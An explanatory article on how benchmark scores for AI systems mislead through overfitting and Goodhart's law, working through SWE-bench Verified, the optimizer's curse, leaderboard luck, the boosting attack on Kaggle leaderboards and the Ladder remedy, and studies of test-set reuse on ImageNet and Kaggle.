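# Overfitting and Goodhart's Law in AI Benchmarks

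## What a benchmark score measures and how it can go wrong

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. Developers publish benchmark scores when they release a model, and customers and forecasters take them as a sign of what the model can do. A score can mislead these readers in two ways. One is overfitting, in which a system owes part of its score to the particular tasks in the set and would do worse on another set of the same kind. The other is that the scoring rule may reward something other than what people want from the system, and working hard to raise the score may widen the difference. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, concerns this second danger. Both failures look the same in the results, as a score that is too high, but a remedy for one may not help with the other.

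### A test of bug fixing

One widely used benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, tests bug fixing. It has 500 tasks, according to *SWE-bench Verified*, a page by Epoch AI, a research group that runs the test itself. Each task comes from a GitHub issue (a public report of a fault in a program, or a request for a change) in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The AI system receives the issue and the project's code and writes a patch, a set of edits to the code. The grader is a program that runs unit tests, short checks that the code behaves as it should, and the score is the percentage of tasks on which the patch passes. Other benchmarks use an answer key, human votes or a second AI model as the grader.

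Users want a system that fixes real bugs, and few care about unit tests for their own sake. In an open-source project, the maintainer judges a fix by reviewing the proposed change (a "pull request") and either merging it into the code or sending it back. The benchmark score is a proxy, or measurable stand-in, for the goal of fixing real bugs. Thomas and Uminsky (2020), in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*, argue that every metric is a proxy in this sense. For example, people count clicks to learn what users like and arrests to learn about crime.

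Liao, Taori and colleagues (2021) make the same distinction when they define a benchmark in *Are We Learning Yet?*. They call a dataset together with a metric a learning problem. A task, such as image classification, is more abstract, and many datasets could represent it. A benchmark is a learning problem that somebody proposes as an indicator of progress on a task, and it can be a poor indicator.

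### Fitting the sample

Overfitting means fitting a model, or a choice among models, to chance features of a finite sample. The 500 tasks are a sample of the bugs that such projects produce. Suppose this sample contains unusually many time-zone bugs. A team tries several versions of its system and keeps the one that scores two points higher than the rest. That version is better at fixing time-zone bugs but no better at fixing bugs in general. The team has overfitted its choice to the sample, even though nobody trained the model on the test.

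A score can also go wrong more directly through contamination, when the test items or their answers appear in a model's training data. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the benchmark as increasingly contaminated.

"Overfitting" has two senses that are easy to confuse. *What is overfitting?*, a short abstract on the philosophy of machine learning, distinguishes a large gap between training error and test error from a complicated model generalizing worse than a simpler one would. The first sense is the relevant one for benchmarks, except that the gap is between error on the test items and error on items nobody has used yet, regardless of how complicated the model is.

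### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

Goodhart's law comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s, several central banks looked for quantities with a stable relation to inflation and adopted them as targets. Thomas and Uminsky report that in most cases the relation broke down once the quantity became a target. Britain changed its approach to monetary management in 1971. In *Problems of Monetary Management*, a 1975 paper reprinted in 1984, Goodhart called the experience that followed "troublesome and at times unhappy" and wrote that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ..." (Goodhart, 1984). The Reserve Bank of Australia, which published the paper in a 1976 conference volume, lists it as the first reference to the law.

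Most people know a shorter version of Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote it in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), a paper on audit in British universities, reworking a line by Keith Hoskin.

The popular short version leaves out two parts of Goodhart's sentence, the regularity (a relation between two quantities) and the pressure put on it, which comes in degrees. In the bug-fixing test, the regularity is the relation between passing the unit tests and satisfying a maintainer. The optimization pressure is how hard selection, search or training pushes the score upward. Without these parts, a reader can apply the short version to overfitting as easily as to a bad proxy, since a test set that a team consults too often also stops being a good measure.

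The American social scientist Donald Campbell had a similar idea, probably before Goodhart did, according to *Building less-flawed metrics* (Manheim, 2023). Campbell's law, from a 1976 paper reprinted as Campbell (2011), states that "the more any quantitative social indicator is used for social decision-making", the stronger the pressures to corrupt it and the more it will distort the process it is meant to monitor. Manheim says that Campbell saw participants exploit metrics, whereas Goodhart saw an inference about a system fail when the rules changed.

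One of Campbell's examples resembles an AI benchmark. In Texarkana, schools paid private contractors according to how much each pupil gained on an achievement test, and the contractors taught the answers to specific items on the final test. Most people thought this scandalous, but Campbell noted that people still debated whether contractors might tutor pupils on similar items from other tests. Memorizing the answers to certain items won't help a pupil with new ones, while drilling on similar items may well help with new items of that type, perhaps without teaching the pupil much more of the subject.

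### The two gaps

A little arithmetic separates these two kinds of damage. Let S be the reported score, F the score that the system would get on average on fresh items from the same source under the same grader, and G the goal, on the same scale. Then

S − G = (S − F) + (F − G)

The term S − F is the sample gap and F − G is the proxy gap. The identity holds for any numbers because F cancels out. It is useful for keeping track of the two gaps separately.

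In an invented example, a system scores 80 on the bug-fixing test. It averages 77 on fresh tasks from the same source, with the same kind of unit tests. Expert reviewers who read its patches for such tasks find 65 percent of them good enough to merge. The published score overstates the goal by 15 points, of which 3 are sample gap and 12 are proxy gap. A developer who eliminated only the overfitting could publish a score of 77, which would still be 12 points too high.

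Either gap can be negative. A grader that rejects valid fixes lowers the proxy gap, and an unlucky draw of tasks lowers the sample gap. A positive sample gap does not prove overfitting. If the tasks were independent draws, the score of a system with a true pass rate of 77 percent would have a standard error of √(0.77 × 0.23 / 500), or about 1.9 points, on a 500-task test, so the system could score 80 by luck. Luck of this kind averages out to zero over many systems that nobody has tuned to the test. Overfitting raises scores on average, because tuning and selection favor errors in that direction.

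Measuring the proxy gap requires judging the work by a better standard than the grader's. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), from the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, does this for SWE-bench Verified. Four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 pull requests written by five AI models from 2024 and 2025, without knowing whether a human or an AI had written them. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written fixes that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68 percent of them. METR therefore divided every acceptance rate by 68 percent, so that a raw rate of 34 percent counts as 50. After this correction, the unit-test score was on average about 24 percentage points higher than the maintainers' acceptance rate, with a standard error of 2.7, compared with about 35 points before it. Some of the rejected patches only had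 poor style, while others broke other code or did not solve the problem.

METR does not treat the difference as a limit on what the models can do, because each had a single attempt and a human developer would normally revise after feedback. The 68 percent figure also calls for caution, because a maintainer's review is still a proxy for the goal, though a closer one, and the size of the proxy gap depends on which judge is used to represent that goal.

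METR's comparison also can't measure the sample gap, because the maintainers reviewed patches for the same tasks that the unit tests had graded. If a model had seen the original fix in its training data, its patch would tend to pass both the unit tests and the maintainer's review. Both figures would then be too high, and the sample gap would be in addition to the 24 points.

### A fresh sample and a new source

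The reverse experiment keeps the grader and changes the tasks. If the team in the earlier example gained two points because the first set had unusually many time-zone bugs, a second random draw of 500 tasks will usually have fewer, and the two points will disappear. Memorized answers to the first set will not help either. But the proxy gap will remain, because if the unit tests do not detect sloppy code, it will pass on the new tasks too. So a score that holds up on new tasks is good evidence against overfitting, but almost no evidence that the grader rewards the right thing.

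Liao and colleagues similarly distinguish internal validity, which concerns a single dataset and metric, from external validity, which concerns how the benchmark relates to the broader task. They count overfitting from reuse of a test set as an internal failure, and a mismatch between the metric and what people care about as an external one. Their categories don't match the two gaps exactly. For example, they treat wrong labels in a test set as mostly an internal problem, but if fresh items are mislabeled at the same rate, the error belongs to the proxy gap.

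All this assumes that the new items come from the same source as the old ones, which is never quite true when somebody re-creates a test set later. Suppose a group wants 500 new tasks in the style of SWE-bench Verified. If it uses recent issues, they will differ from the original ones because maintainers have since fixed many of the easy bugs and other contributors now write the reports and unit tests. If it uses old issues, it can only choose from those the first group didn't use. Either way, new people decide which tasks are clear enough to keep, and small differences in their strictness change how hard the test is.

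Call the expected score on the re-created test F′. The drop that the group observes is

S − F′ = (S − F) + (F − F′)

and only the first bracket is the sample gap. The second is the effect of the new source. If the invented system above scored 74 on the re-created test, a hasty reader would blame 6 points on overfitting when 3 of them came from harder tasks. The pattern across systems helps to tell the two apart. A harder source should also pull down systems whose developers never looked at the old test, whereas overfitting should hurt most those whose developers leaned on it. The cleaner method needs foresight: the makers collect 1,000 tasks at the start, split them at random, and lock one half away. Those two halves do come from the same source, for as long as the locked half stays secret.

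### Four ways for pressure to break the link

Goodhart's law leaves open how pressure makes a proxy fail. The mathematician Scott Garrabrant proposed four mechanisms in an online essay, *Goodhart Taxonomy* (2017). Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, then worked them out more formally, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute announced their paper in *New paper* (2018), a blog post of 27 March. In brief, the four are:

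- Regressional Goodhart: selecting for a high proxy also selects for the error in the proxy.
- Extremal Goodhart: optimization moves into a region where the proxy's earlier relation to the goal no longer holds.
- Causal Goodhart: an intervention raises the proxy by a route that does not raise the goal.
- Adversarial Goodhart: an agent with a different goal exploits the fact that somebody is using the proxy.

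Manheim and Garrabrant reserve the term "Goodhart effect" for cases in which optimization causes the relation between proxy and goal to collapse, so a gap between the two is not enough. Unit tests may have missed bad patches before any developer optimized for the score, and this could account for most of the 24-point gap METR found. METR also found that the unit-test score rose 9.6 points a year faster than the score based on maintainers' decisions, but it regards this as weak evidence. The difference shrinks to an uncertain 4.1 points a year when only the leading model at each date is counted. The gap in points would also widen as scores rose if maintainers always accepted half of the passing patches, even though the relation between the two scores would not have changed.

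Overfitting describes where an error lies, while the four Goodhart variants describe how it arose, so one case can carry both labels. Suppose a team tests fifty versions of its bug fixer and publishes the best score. This is overfitting because the error lies in the sample gap, since the winner was partly lucky with these 500 tasks. It is also regressional Goodhart because the error came from selecting on a noisy score. Garrabrant treats setting data aside for testing as a way to correct for regressional Goodhart, because the second measurement has errors of its own. He also classes many cases of overfitting as extremal Goodhart.

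Regressional Goodhart can produce error in either gap, however. If the same team compared its fifty versions on an unlimited supply of fresh tasks, there would be no sample gap. The version with the highest pass rate would still tend to be one whose patches do better on the unit tests than they would in a maintainer's review. The whole error would then be in the proxy gap.

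## Picking the best of many noisy scores

How much luck a winning score contains depends on how noisy the scores are and how many candidates compete. Manheim and Garrabrant model regressional Goodhart as

M = G + noise

where M is the proxy (here a benchmark score), G is the goal, and the noise is a random error that has nothing to do with G. The noise averages zero over all candidates. Among the candidates with the highest M it averages more than zero, because a very high total usually comes from a good model and a lucky error together.

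### How far to discount a score

Suppose that G and the noise both follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. The best guess of G is then a straight line in M, whose slope is the covariance of G and M divided by the variance of M. Since the noise is independent of G, this covariance is simply the variance of G. Writing μ for the average goal across candidates,

E[G | M = m] = μ + (m − μ) × Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(noise))

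A good estimate of the true score therefore keeps only a fraction of the measured score's distance from the average. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of optimization against a learned reward, gives the same formula and shows that it also holds approximately for non-normal noise that stays within a small range.

This example assumes a perfect grader, so the only noise comes from the finite set of items. A group of models has true accuracies that average 80 percent with a standard deviation of 2 points, and each model is tested on 1,000 items. The standard error of a score is about 1.26 points, a variance of 1.6, so the fraction of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between models is 4 / (4 + 1.6), or 0.71. The best guess for a model's true accuracy keeps that fraction of its score's distance from the average, so a model that scores 84 probably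 has a true accuracy near 82.9. If the models were all equally good, the fraction would be zero, and the best guess for each would be 80 whatever it scored.

### Twenty equal models

Suppose 20 models each have a true accuracy of 80 percent, and each answers its own random sample of 1,000 items. The standard error of each score is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1000), or 1.26 points. The highest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. The highest score will therefore be about 80 + 1.87 × 1.26 = 82.4 percent on average, with the extra 2.4 points due entirely to chance.

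The multiplier grows slowly with the number of candidates because a new candidate raises the maximum only if it beats every earlier one, and large errors are rare. The multiplier is 0.56 for two candidates, 1.54 for ten, 2.51 for a hundred and 3.24 for a thousand, and it is always below √(2 ln n) for n candidates. Going from 20 models to 1,000 would add only about 1.7 points to the expected top score.

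Adding test items reduces the inflation, but slowly, because the standard error falls with the square root of the number of items. Halving the inflation takes four times as many items. With 4,000 items, the best of the 20 models would score 81.2 percent. Even very large tests can fail to separate close rivals. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with 12,032 questions, *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) could not reliably separate 4 of the 9 pairs of adjacent models in the top ten.

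The standard error may also be too low. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) distinguishes between data noise, which comes from the sampling of questions, and prediction noise, which comes from randomness in a model's answers. Running a model several times on the same questions reduces only the prediction noise. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40 to 60 percent too small.

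Correlated errors reduce the winner's expected excess. Real benchmarks give every model the same items, so an easy set raises all the scores together and does not help one model beat another. If the errors of any two models have a correlation of 0.5, the expected excess is multiplied by √(1 − 0.5), which reduces it from 2.4 points to 1.7. If the correlation were perfect, no model could win by luck, though all the scores could still be wrong by the same amount.

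Scoring the winner on a second test set removes the inflation. Its good luck on the first 1,000 items doesn't affect the next 1,000, where the winner will average 80 percent. This works only if the first test alone decides the winner. If a developer retests all 20 models and publishes the highest new score, that score will again be 2.4 points too high on average.

This assumes that the 20 models existed before anyone saw a score. Using earlier scores to design later models can do more damage.

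### The optimizer's curse

The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler called this problem the optimizer's curse in a 2006 paper in *Management Science*. They considered a decision maker who estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate. Even though each estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average, the chosen option is, on average, worth less than its estimate.

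Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, gives a short proof. Let w be the option with the highest estimate and b the option that is truly best. Then

estimate(w) − value(w) ≥ estimate(w) − value(b) ≥ estimate(b) − value(b)

The first step holds because no option is worth more than b, and the second because no estimate is higher than w's. The right-hand side averages zero because b's estimate is unbiased, so the left-hand side, which is the disappointment, averages zero or more. The proof does not need normal distributions, independent errors or equally noisy estimates.

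Disappointment is greatest when the options have equal true values, and it shrinks as those values move apart. Smith and Winkler simulated three options with equally spaced true values, giving each estimate an error with a standard deviation of one. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) fixed a mistake in the simulation that had made the published disappointment figures too low. With no separation, the expected disappointment is 0.85 standard deviations. With a separation of one standard deviation, it is 0.54 (the original paper had 0.22), and the decision maker picks the best option 73 percent of the time. With a separation of two, it is 0.21, and the decision maker picks the best option 92 percent of the time.

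*The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, stresses that the "curse" is an overly optimistic forecast and that the decision itself may be perfectly good. The related term "winner's curse" comes from auctions, where the consequences can be worse because the lowest bidder for a contract has probably underestimated the cost and may lose money. Statisticians also use the term more broadly. *Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2019) applies it to the policy that performs best in a randomized trial, for which the usual estimates are biased and the usual confidence intervals are unreliable.

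### How much luck leaderboards contain

Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated the winner's curse on 14 benchmarks for language models. For SWE-bench Verified, they used a February 2026 snapshot with 173 entries, each a model together with the software that runs it. They drew 268 tasks at random from the 500, allowing repeats, re-ranked the entries on that draw, and recorded how far the winner's score on the draw exceeded its score on all 500 tasks. They averaged this excess over 5,000 draws and scaled it down, because a smaller draw is noisier than the full benchmark.

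The two tied leaders had scored 79.2 percent, and the estimated inflation was 0.9 points. That is small, but it is larger than 7 of the 13 increases in the top score on SWE-bench Verified in 2025. Across the 14 benchmarks, the inflation ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points, and the largest figure came from an instruction-following test with only 50 tasks.

The formula for equal models with independent errors would have predicted almost 5 points for 173 entries on 500 tasks. The estimate of 0.9 points is probably so much lower because most entries are too weak to win by luck and strong entries tend to pass and fail the same tasks. That estimate is uncertain, and other ways of resampling gave 1.1 to 1.2 points.

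Xu and colleagues also tested their method by splitting each benchmark's tasks in half at random, picking the leader on one half and scoring it on the other. The leader's two scores differed by 2.38 points on average, and the correction cut this to 0.73. The uncorrected difference overstates the problem for the full benchmarks, because halving the number of tasks makes the random error in a score about 1.4 times as large.

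### What unlimited items would leave behind

Both halves of a split benchmark use the same grader, so this check can't detect a grader that favors some models over others. Suppose that the unit tests in a bug-fixing benchmark miss a certain kind of sloppy code, and that some models write more of it than others. Each model then carries a persistent grading error, which appears on every new set of tasks. The noise now has two parts:

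M = G + B + E

Here B is the model's persistent grading error (its proxy gap), and E is its luck with this particular set of items (its sample gap).

In the example of the 20 equal models, whose goal is 80 percent, B now varies between models with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 3 points. The table shows the expected results for the winner.

| Grader | Items | Winner's published score | Winner's average on fresh items |
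|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1,000 | 82.4 | 80.0 |
| Perfect | 4,000 | 81.2 | 80.0 |
| Perfect | Unlimited | 80.0 | 80.0 |
| Persistent errors | 1,000 | 86.1 | 85.2 |
| Persistent errors | 4,000 | 85.7 | 85.5 |
| Persistent errors | Unlimited | 85.6 | 85.6 |

Enough items eliminate the problem if the grader is perfect, but if it has persistent errors, the winner still scores 85.6 percent with an unlimited number of items. The winner's proxy gap grows slightly, from 5.2 points to 5.6, because a longer test more reliably selects the model with the most favorable grading error.

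In the fourth row, a developer who retests the winner on fresh items sees its score drop by only 0.9 points. The developer might conclude that the original score was nearly right, although 5.2 points of error remain.

As with the fifty bug fixers earlier, only the error that would disappear with unlimited items is overfitting. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* treats overfitting as a special case of Goodhart's law in which the proxy is the score on a finite sample. This usage is consistent, but it makes the distinction easy to lose because it puts the 0.9 points and the 5.2 points under one name, even though they need different remedies.

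Only differences in B between models count as regressional error. If the grader overrated every model by 24 points, the average METR found for SWE-bench Verified, every score would be inflated but the ranking would not change. When choosing between models, how much the gap varies between them therefore matters more than its average size.

### Why the top scorer is usually still the best choice

The slope in the formula for E[G | M] is positive whenever the models' goals differ, so a higher score always means a higher expected goal. *Goodhart Taxonomy* therefore recommends choosing the option with the largest proxy value when regressional error is the only problem. Suppose the goals of the 20 models have a standard deviation of 2 points, the grading errors have a standard deviation of 3 points, and the test has 1,000 items. The winner will score about 87.1 percent and have a goal of about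 82.0. The score overstates the goal by about 5 points, but the buyer still gets a model about 2 points better than a random pick.

This advice assumes, among other things, that all the scores are equally noisy. Suppose one model scored 84 percent on 5,000 items and another scored 86 percent on 100 items, with a perfect grader and the same spread of true accuracies. The formula puts the first at about 83.7 and the second at about 81.2, so the model with the lower score is the better choice. A comment on the online essay *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives a starker example with ten boxes of gold coins. One box holds 50 coins and is labeled correctly. The other nine hold 45 coins each, but their labels have large random errors, and the highest of those labels reads 60.

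The shape of the noise matters too. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes a goal with a standard deviation of 1 and a proxy that is always exactly 10 too high or 10 too low, with even odds. A proxy value of 11 then almost certainly means a goal of 1, and a value of −8 almost certainly means a goal of 2, so picking the higher proxy value gives the worse option.

Smith and Winkler handle these cases by using Bayes' rule to combine each estimate with a prior (what one believed about the options beforehand) and ranking the options by the result. When all the options have the same prior and equal, normal noise, this lowers the high scores without changing their order. Demski and Garrabrant point out that the calculation is often intractable, and that its result is only as trustworthy as the prior. For a benchmark, the hard part is estimating the spread of the grading errors,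 which nobody can learn from the scores alone.

Very large errors also need to be rare enough. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves that if the error is independent of the goal, its extremes are sufficiently rare, and the goal has no upper limit, then the expected goal rises without limit as selection on the proxy becomes stricter. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) constructs a case in which huge errors are much more common and tend to occur when the goal is low, so stricter selection drives the expected goal down to its minimum. This problem matters less for a percentage score, which cannot exceed 100, than for a learned reward with no ceiling.

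### Is this really Goodhart's law?

An extreme measurement tends to be followed by a more ordinary one, which statisticians call regression to the mean. The student with the best mark in one exam will probably do a little worse in the next, but that doesn't mean the exam has stopped working. Critics of the regressional category of Goodhart's law object that it merely gives this familiar fact a more alarming name.

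The objection is strong. Goodhart's law describes a relation that collapses, but when M = G + noise and both G and the noise are normally distributed, the expected goal lies on the same straight line at every score, however hard anyone selects. Anyone who knew that line could predict how far the winner's true value would fall short of its score on average.

The correlation between score and true accuracy does weaken among the top scorers, though. In the group with a perfect grader and true accuracies spread by 2 points, it is about 0.85 across all models but only about 0.51 among the top 5 percent of scorers, because their scores lie close together while their luck still varies. Majka and El-Mhamdi show that with normal errors this correlation approaches zero as selection becomes stricter, even though the goal keeps rising. They call this the benign form of Goodhart's law. A leaderboard can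 therefore be useful for finding strong models even when it is a poor guide to which of the leaders is strongest.

Manheim and Garrabrant argue that regressional error is the most fundamental of the four categories because no inexact measure can avoid it. For the same reason, its presence is not evidence that a particular benchmark has gone wrong. It is still useful as a correction to apply before looking for anything worse. For example, if the best of 20 closely matched models drops 2 points on a fresh test of 1,000 items, selection alone is enough to explain the drop. If the goal falls while the score rises, however, regressional error with normal noise cannot be the whole explanation, because under that model the two always rise together.

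## Using one test set again and again

Real developers, unlike the makers of the 20 models in the previous section, look at a score, change their model and test it again on the same items, sometimes for years. Adaptive overfitting is overfitting that occurs because people use earlier scores to design later models. It can happen even if the test items stay secret and no answers leak into the training data, because every score gives developers a little information about the items.

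### Why feedback breaks the usual guarantee

Suppose a test has 10,000 randomly drawn items, and a developer finished the model before the draw. The model's score is an average over 10,000 independent trials, and such an average rarely ends up far from its expected value. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, puts the chance that the score misses the true accuracy by more than ε at no more than 2 exp(−2ε²n) for n items. With k models, the chance that at least one score misses by that much is at most k times as large:

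P(any of the k scores is off by more than ε) ≤ 2k exp(−2ε²n)

Setting the right-hand side to 5 percent and solving for ε gives

ε = √(ln(2k / 0.05) / (2n))

For 1,000 models and 10,000 items, this is √(10.6 / 20,000), or about 0.023. With 95 percent probability, all 1,000 scores are within 2.3 points of the true accuracies. The margin is 1.4 points for a single model and only 3.0 points for a million, because it depends on k only through its logarithm.

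This calculation assumes that nobody designed a model by looking at scores on these items. The team whose bug fixer gained two points because the sample contained unusually many time-zone bugs might base its next version on that one. The new version's design would then depend partly on chance features of the sample, so the items would no longer test it independently. Blum and Hardt (2015) point out in *The Ladder* that Hoeffding's inequality no longer applies in this case.

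One repair is to count every model that the team might have built under every possible sequence of scores, as *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* does (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019). A score on n items can take n + 1 values, so a team with a fixed way of reacting to scores could arrive at up to (n + 1)^(k−1) different models in k rounds. Replacing k with that number in the formula gives a margin of about 68 points for 10,000 items and 1,000 rounds, which is too wide to be a useful guarantee. With this count, the worst-case error grows as √(k/n) instead of √(ln k / n), apart from a logarithmic factor.

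Scientists have the same problem when they choose each analysis after seeing the results of the last one. Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) calls this one of the main explanations for false research findings, and uses a term for it from the statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken, the "garden of the forking paths".

### The boosting attack

Blum and Hardt showed that the error can actually reach the order of √(k/n) given by the proof. Their setting is Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions. Kaggle publishes the test inputs but keeps the correct labels secret, and contestants submit predicted labels. During the competition, a public leaderboard shows each team's score on one part of the test set. A private leaderboard, which uses the rest, determines the winners at the end.

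The attack climbs the public leaderboard without using the inputs at all. For a test with yes-or-no answers, it has four steps:

1. Submit k lists of random answers.
2. Note the score of each list.
3. Keep the lists that scored at least 50 percent.
4. For each item, submit the answer that most of the kept lists gave.

The name comes from boosting, a technique that combines many weak predictors into a strong one. Suppose the public part has 10,000 items and the attacker submits 1,000 random lists. Their scores scatter around 50 percent with a standard deviation of half a point, so the kept lists average about 50.4 percent. Each kept list is slightly more likely to be right than wrong on any item. A majority vote among the roughly 500 kept lists adds up these small advantages and scores about 57 percent, while the luckiest single list would score only about 51.6 percent. With 10,000 random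 lists, the majority vote would reach about 71 percent.

On new items, the final list would still be right only half the time, so the sample gap is 7 points for 1,000 lists. The proxy gap is zero if the answer key is correct and accuracy is what the organizer cares about. The attack is adversarial, but it creates only a sample gap, so a single test on fresh items would expose it.

Blum and Hardt tried the attack on 12,000 random labels, of which 4,000 determined the public score. On the other 8,000, the final list did about as well as a coin toss, but its public score was well above chance and rose with the number of submissions. Kaggle rounded its scores at the time, but only to the fifth decimal place. With 4,000 labels, their proof that the attack works applies unless scores are rounded to about 0.016 or more coarsely.

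### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's remedy starts from the observation that a leaderboard only has to be right about the best submission so far. Their algorithm, the Ladder, handles each new submission as follows:

1. Compute its score on the hidden items.
2. If the score beats the previous best by more than a fixed step, such as one point, publish it, rounded to the nearest multiple of the step.
3. Otherwise, publish the previous best again.

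A contestant whose submission falls short learns only that it did not beat the record by enough, which leaves an attacker with far fewer useful lists to combine. Of 1,000 random lists, about 500 score above 50 percent, but only seven or eight would set a new record even if the step were zero. Blum and Hardt changed the attack to combine only these record-setters, which makes it more effective against the Ladder. The error in the published score was still no larger than expected for the best of k random lists.

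The proof counts possible histories. If scores run from 0 to 1 and the step is η, the record can improve at most about 1/η times. The leaderboard's history consists only of the rounds in which the record improved and the new value each time. There are far fewer such histories than (n + 1)^(k−1), so adding up the risk over every model that might appear works again. The error in the best published score is at most of order (log(kn) / n)^(1/3), however the contestant reacts to the feedback. Blum and Hardt also prove that no method can get the error below order √(log k / n), even for models fixed in advance.

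A fixed step is hard to choose before a competition starts, so they also offer a version that publishes a new score only if the improvement exceeds its standard error. They replayed 1,785 submissions to a Kaggle competition on photo quality through this version, and the rankings hardly changed. The replay is evidence that the Ladder is usable, but not that it was needed, because little overfitting had occurred in that competition.

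The protection applies to each account separately, and *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the test set must grow in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds. Small test sets are also vulnerable. In *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions*, Chaibub Neto, Hoff and colleagues (2016) simulated a contest with 120 samples, about a third of them for the leaderboard, and 1,000 input variables that had no real relation to the outcome. Their attacker submitted one model per variable, kept the variable that produced the last jump in the published score, and repeated the search to add more variables one at a time. After ten rounds, the attacker's error was about 0.4 on the leaderboard, while the expected error on new data was close to 1. This is consistent with Blum and Hardt's theorem, whose guarantee is very weak for so few samples. Chaibub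 Neto and colleagues propose publishing an average score over random redraws of the leaderboard data, which makes it harder to tell which variable helped.

### Ten years of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Something like the attack happens in real competitions. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a Kaggle contest on data about the Higgs boson, with almost 2,000 participants. One team adjusted its parameters semi-automatically to raise its public score and led the public leaderboard, but came eighth in the final ranking. *MLE-bench* (2024), which tests AI agents on past Kaggle competitions, compares the agents' scores with the private leaderboards because submissions sometimes overfit the public ones. Such cases do not show how large the effect usually is.

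*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) measured the effect of test-set reuse for two collections of labeled photographs, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Researchers had competed on both for almost ten years and commonly tuned their models on the test images. Recht and colleagues collected new test sets of 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet, following the original procedures as closely as they could. For ImageNet, they searched the photo-sharing site Flickr for pictures from a similar period, then paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to select those that showed the right object.

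Every model did worse on the new images, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 points on ImageNet. The table shows the top model on each original test set alongside a much older approach.

| Test | Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Top model | 98.4 | 95.5 | 2.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features | 85.6 | 73.1 | 12.5 |
| ImageNet | Top model | 82.9 | 72.2 | 10.7 |
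| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 12.5 |

Sampling error in the new test sets could shift accuracy by only about one point in either direction. The rest of the drop must come from adaptive overfitting or from a difference between the old and new images. The latest models tended to lose less accuracy than earlier ones, whereas overfitting should have hurt them most, since their developers had the most earlier scores to learn from. A straight line fits the relation between old and new accuracy well, with a slope of 1.69 on CIFAR-10 and 1.11 on ImageNet, so each point gained on the original test came with a gain of more than one point on the new one. The ranking of the models barely changed.

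Recht and colleagues also tested how much the choice of images matters. They recorded what share of the workers had selected each image, and used these shares to build three versions of the new ImageNet test from the same pool of Flickr photographs. In the version closest to the original test, workers had selected the average image 73 percent of the time, and the models' accuracy fell by 11.8 points on average. When the average share was 85 percent, accuracy fell by 3.2 points, and at 93 percent it rose by 2.1. All three versions contained correctly labeled images, but the strictness of the filter changed average accuracy by about 14 points, so an 11-point drop can occur without any overfitting.

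The study cannot rule out all adaptive overfitting, though. Recht and colleagues note that overfitting might have lowered every model's new score by roughly the same amount, which would leave the slope and the ranking unchanged. The slope of 1.69 on CIFAR-10 is also not decisive, because a harder test tends to spread out models bunched near the top of an easier one. Without any overfitting, the slope might have been even steeper.

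### 120 Kaggle competitions

A constant drop would show up if the old and new items came from the same source. Kaggle's public and private test sets usually come from the same source, because the organizers split one set at random. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared public and private scores in 120 classification competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. Contestants saw only the public scores while they worked, so systematically higher public scores would indicate adaptive overfitting.

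Roelofs and colleagues looked most closely at the 34 competitions that used plain accuracy as the score. In all but one, the submissions' public and private accuracies were close. The largest of these competitions had more than 35,000 submissions. They then looked only at the top 10 percent of submissions by public score, where overfitting should be worst. Among the four competitions with the most submissions, public scores were about a point too high in one and about a point too low in another.

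In most competitions, the average difference between public and private accuracy across all submissions was within 2 points, and it was negative about as often as positive. Five competitions had larger differences. In one, the organizers had not split the data at random. The other four had test sets that were very small or effectively small, such as one with about 4,000 brain recordings from only seven people. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 items as a reasonable minimum to protect against adaptive overfitting. The 86 competitions scored by measures other than accuracy showed a similar pattern, but Kaggle's data did not allow error bars for them.

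A stricter statistical test did find traces of overfitting. For each submission, Roelofs and colleagues asked how often a random split would produce a difference as large as the observed one. Large differences were more common than chance would predict in most of the competitions they examined in detail. They were most common among the top submissions and least common among each team's first submission, as one would expect if feedback caused some overfitting. However, the test treats submissions as independent, although many used the same software, and in a very large test set it detects differences too small to matter.

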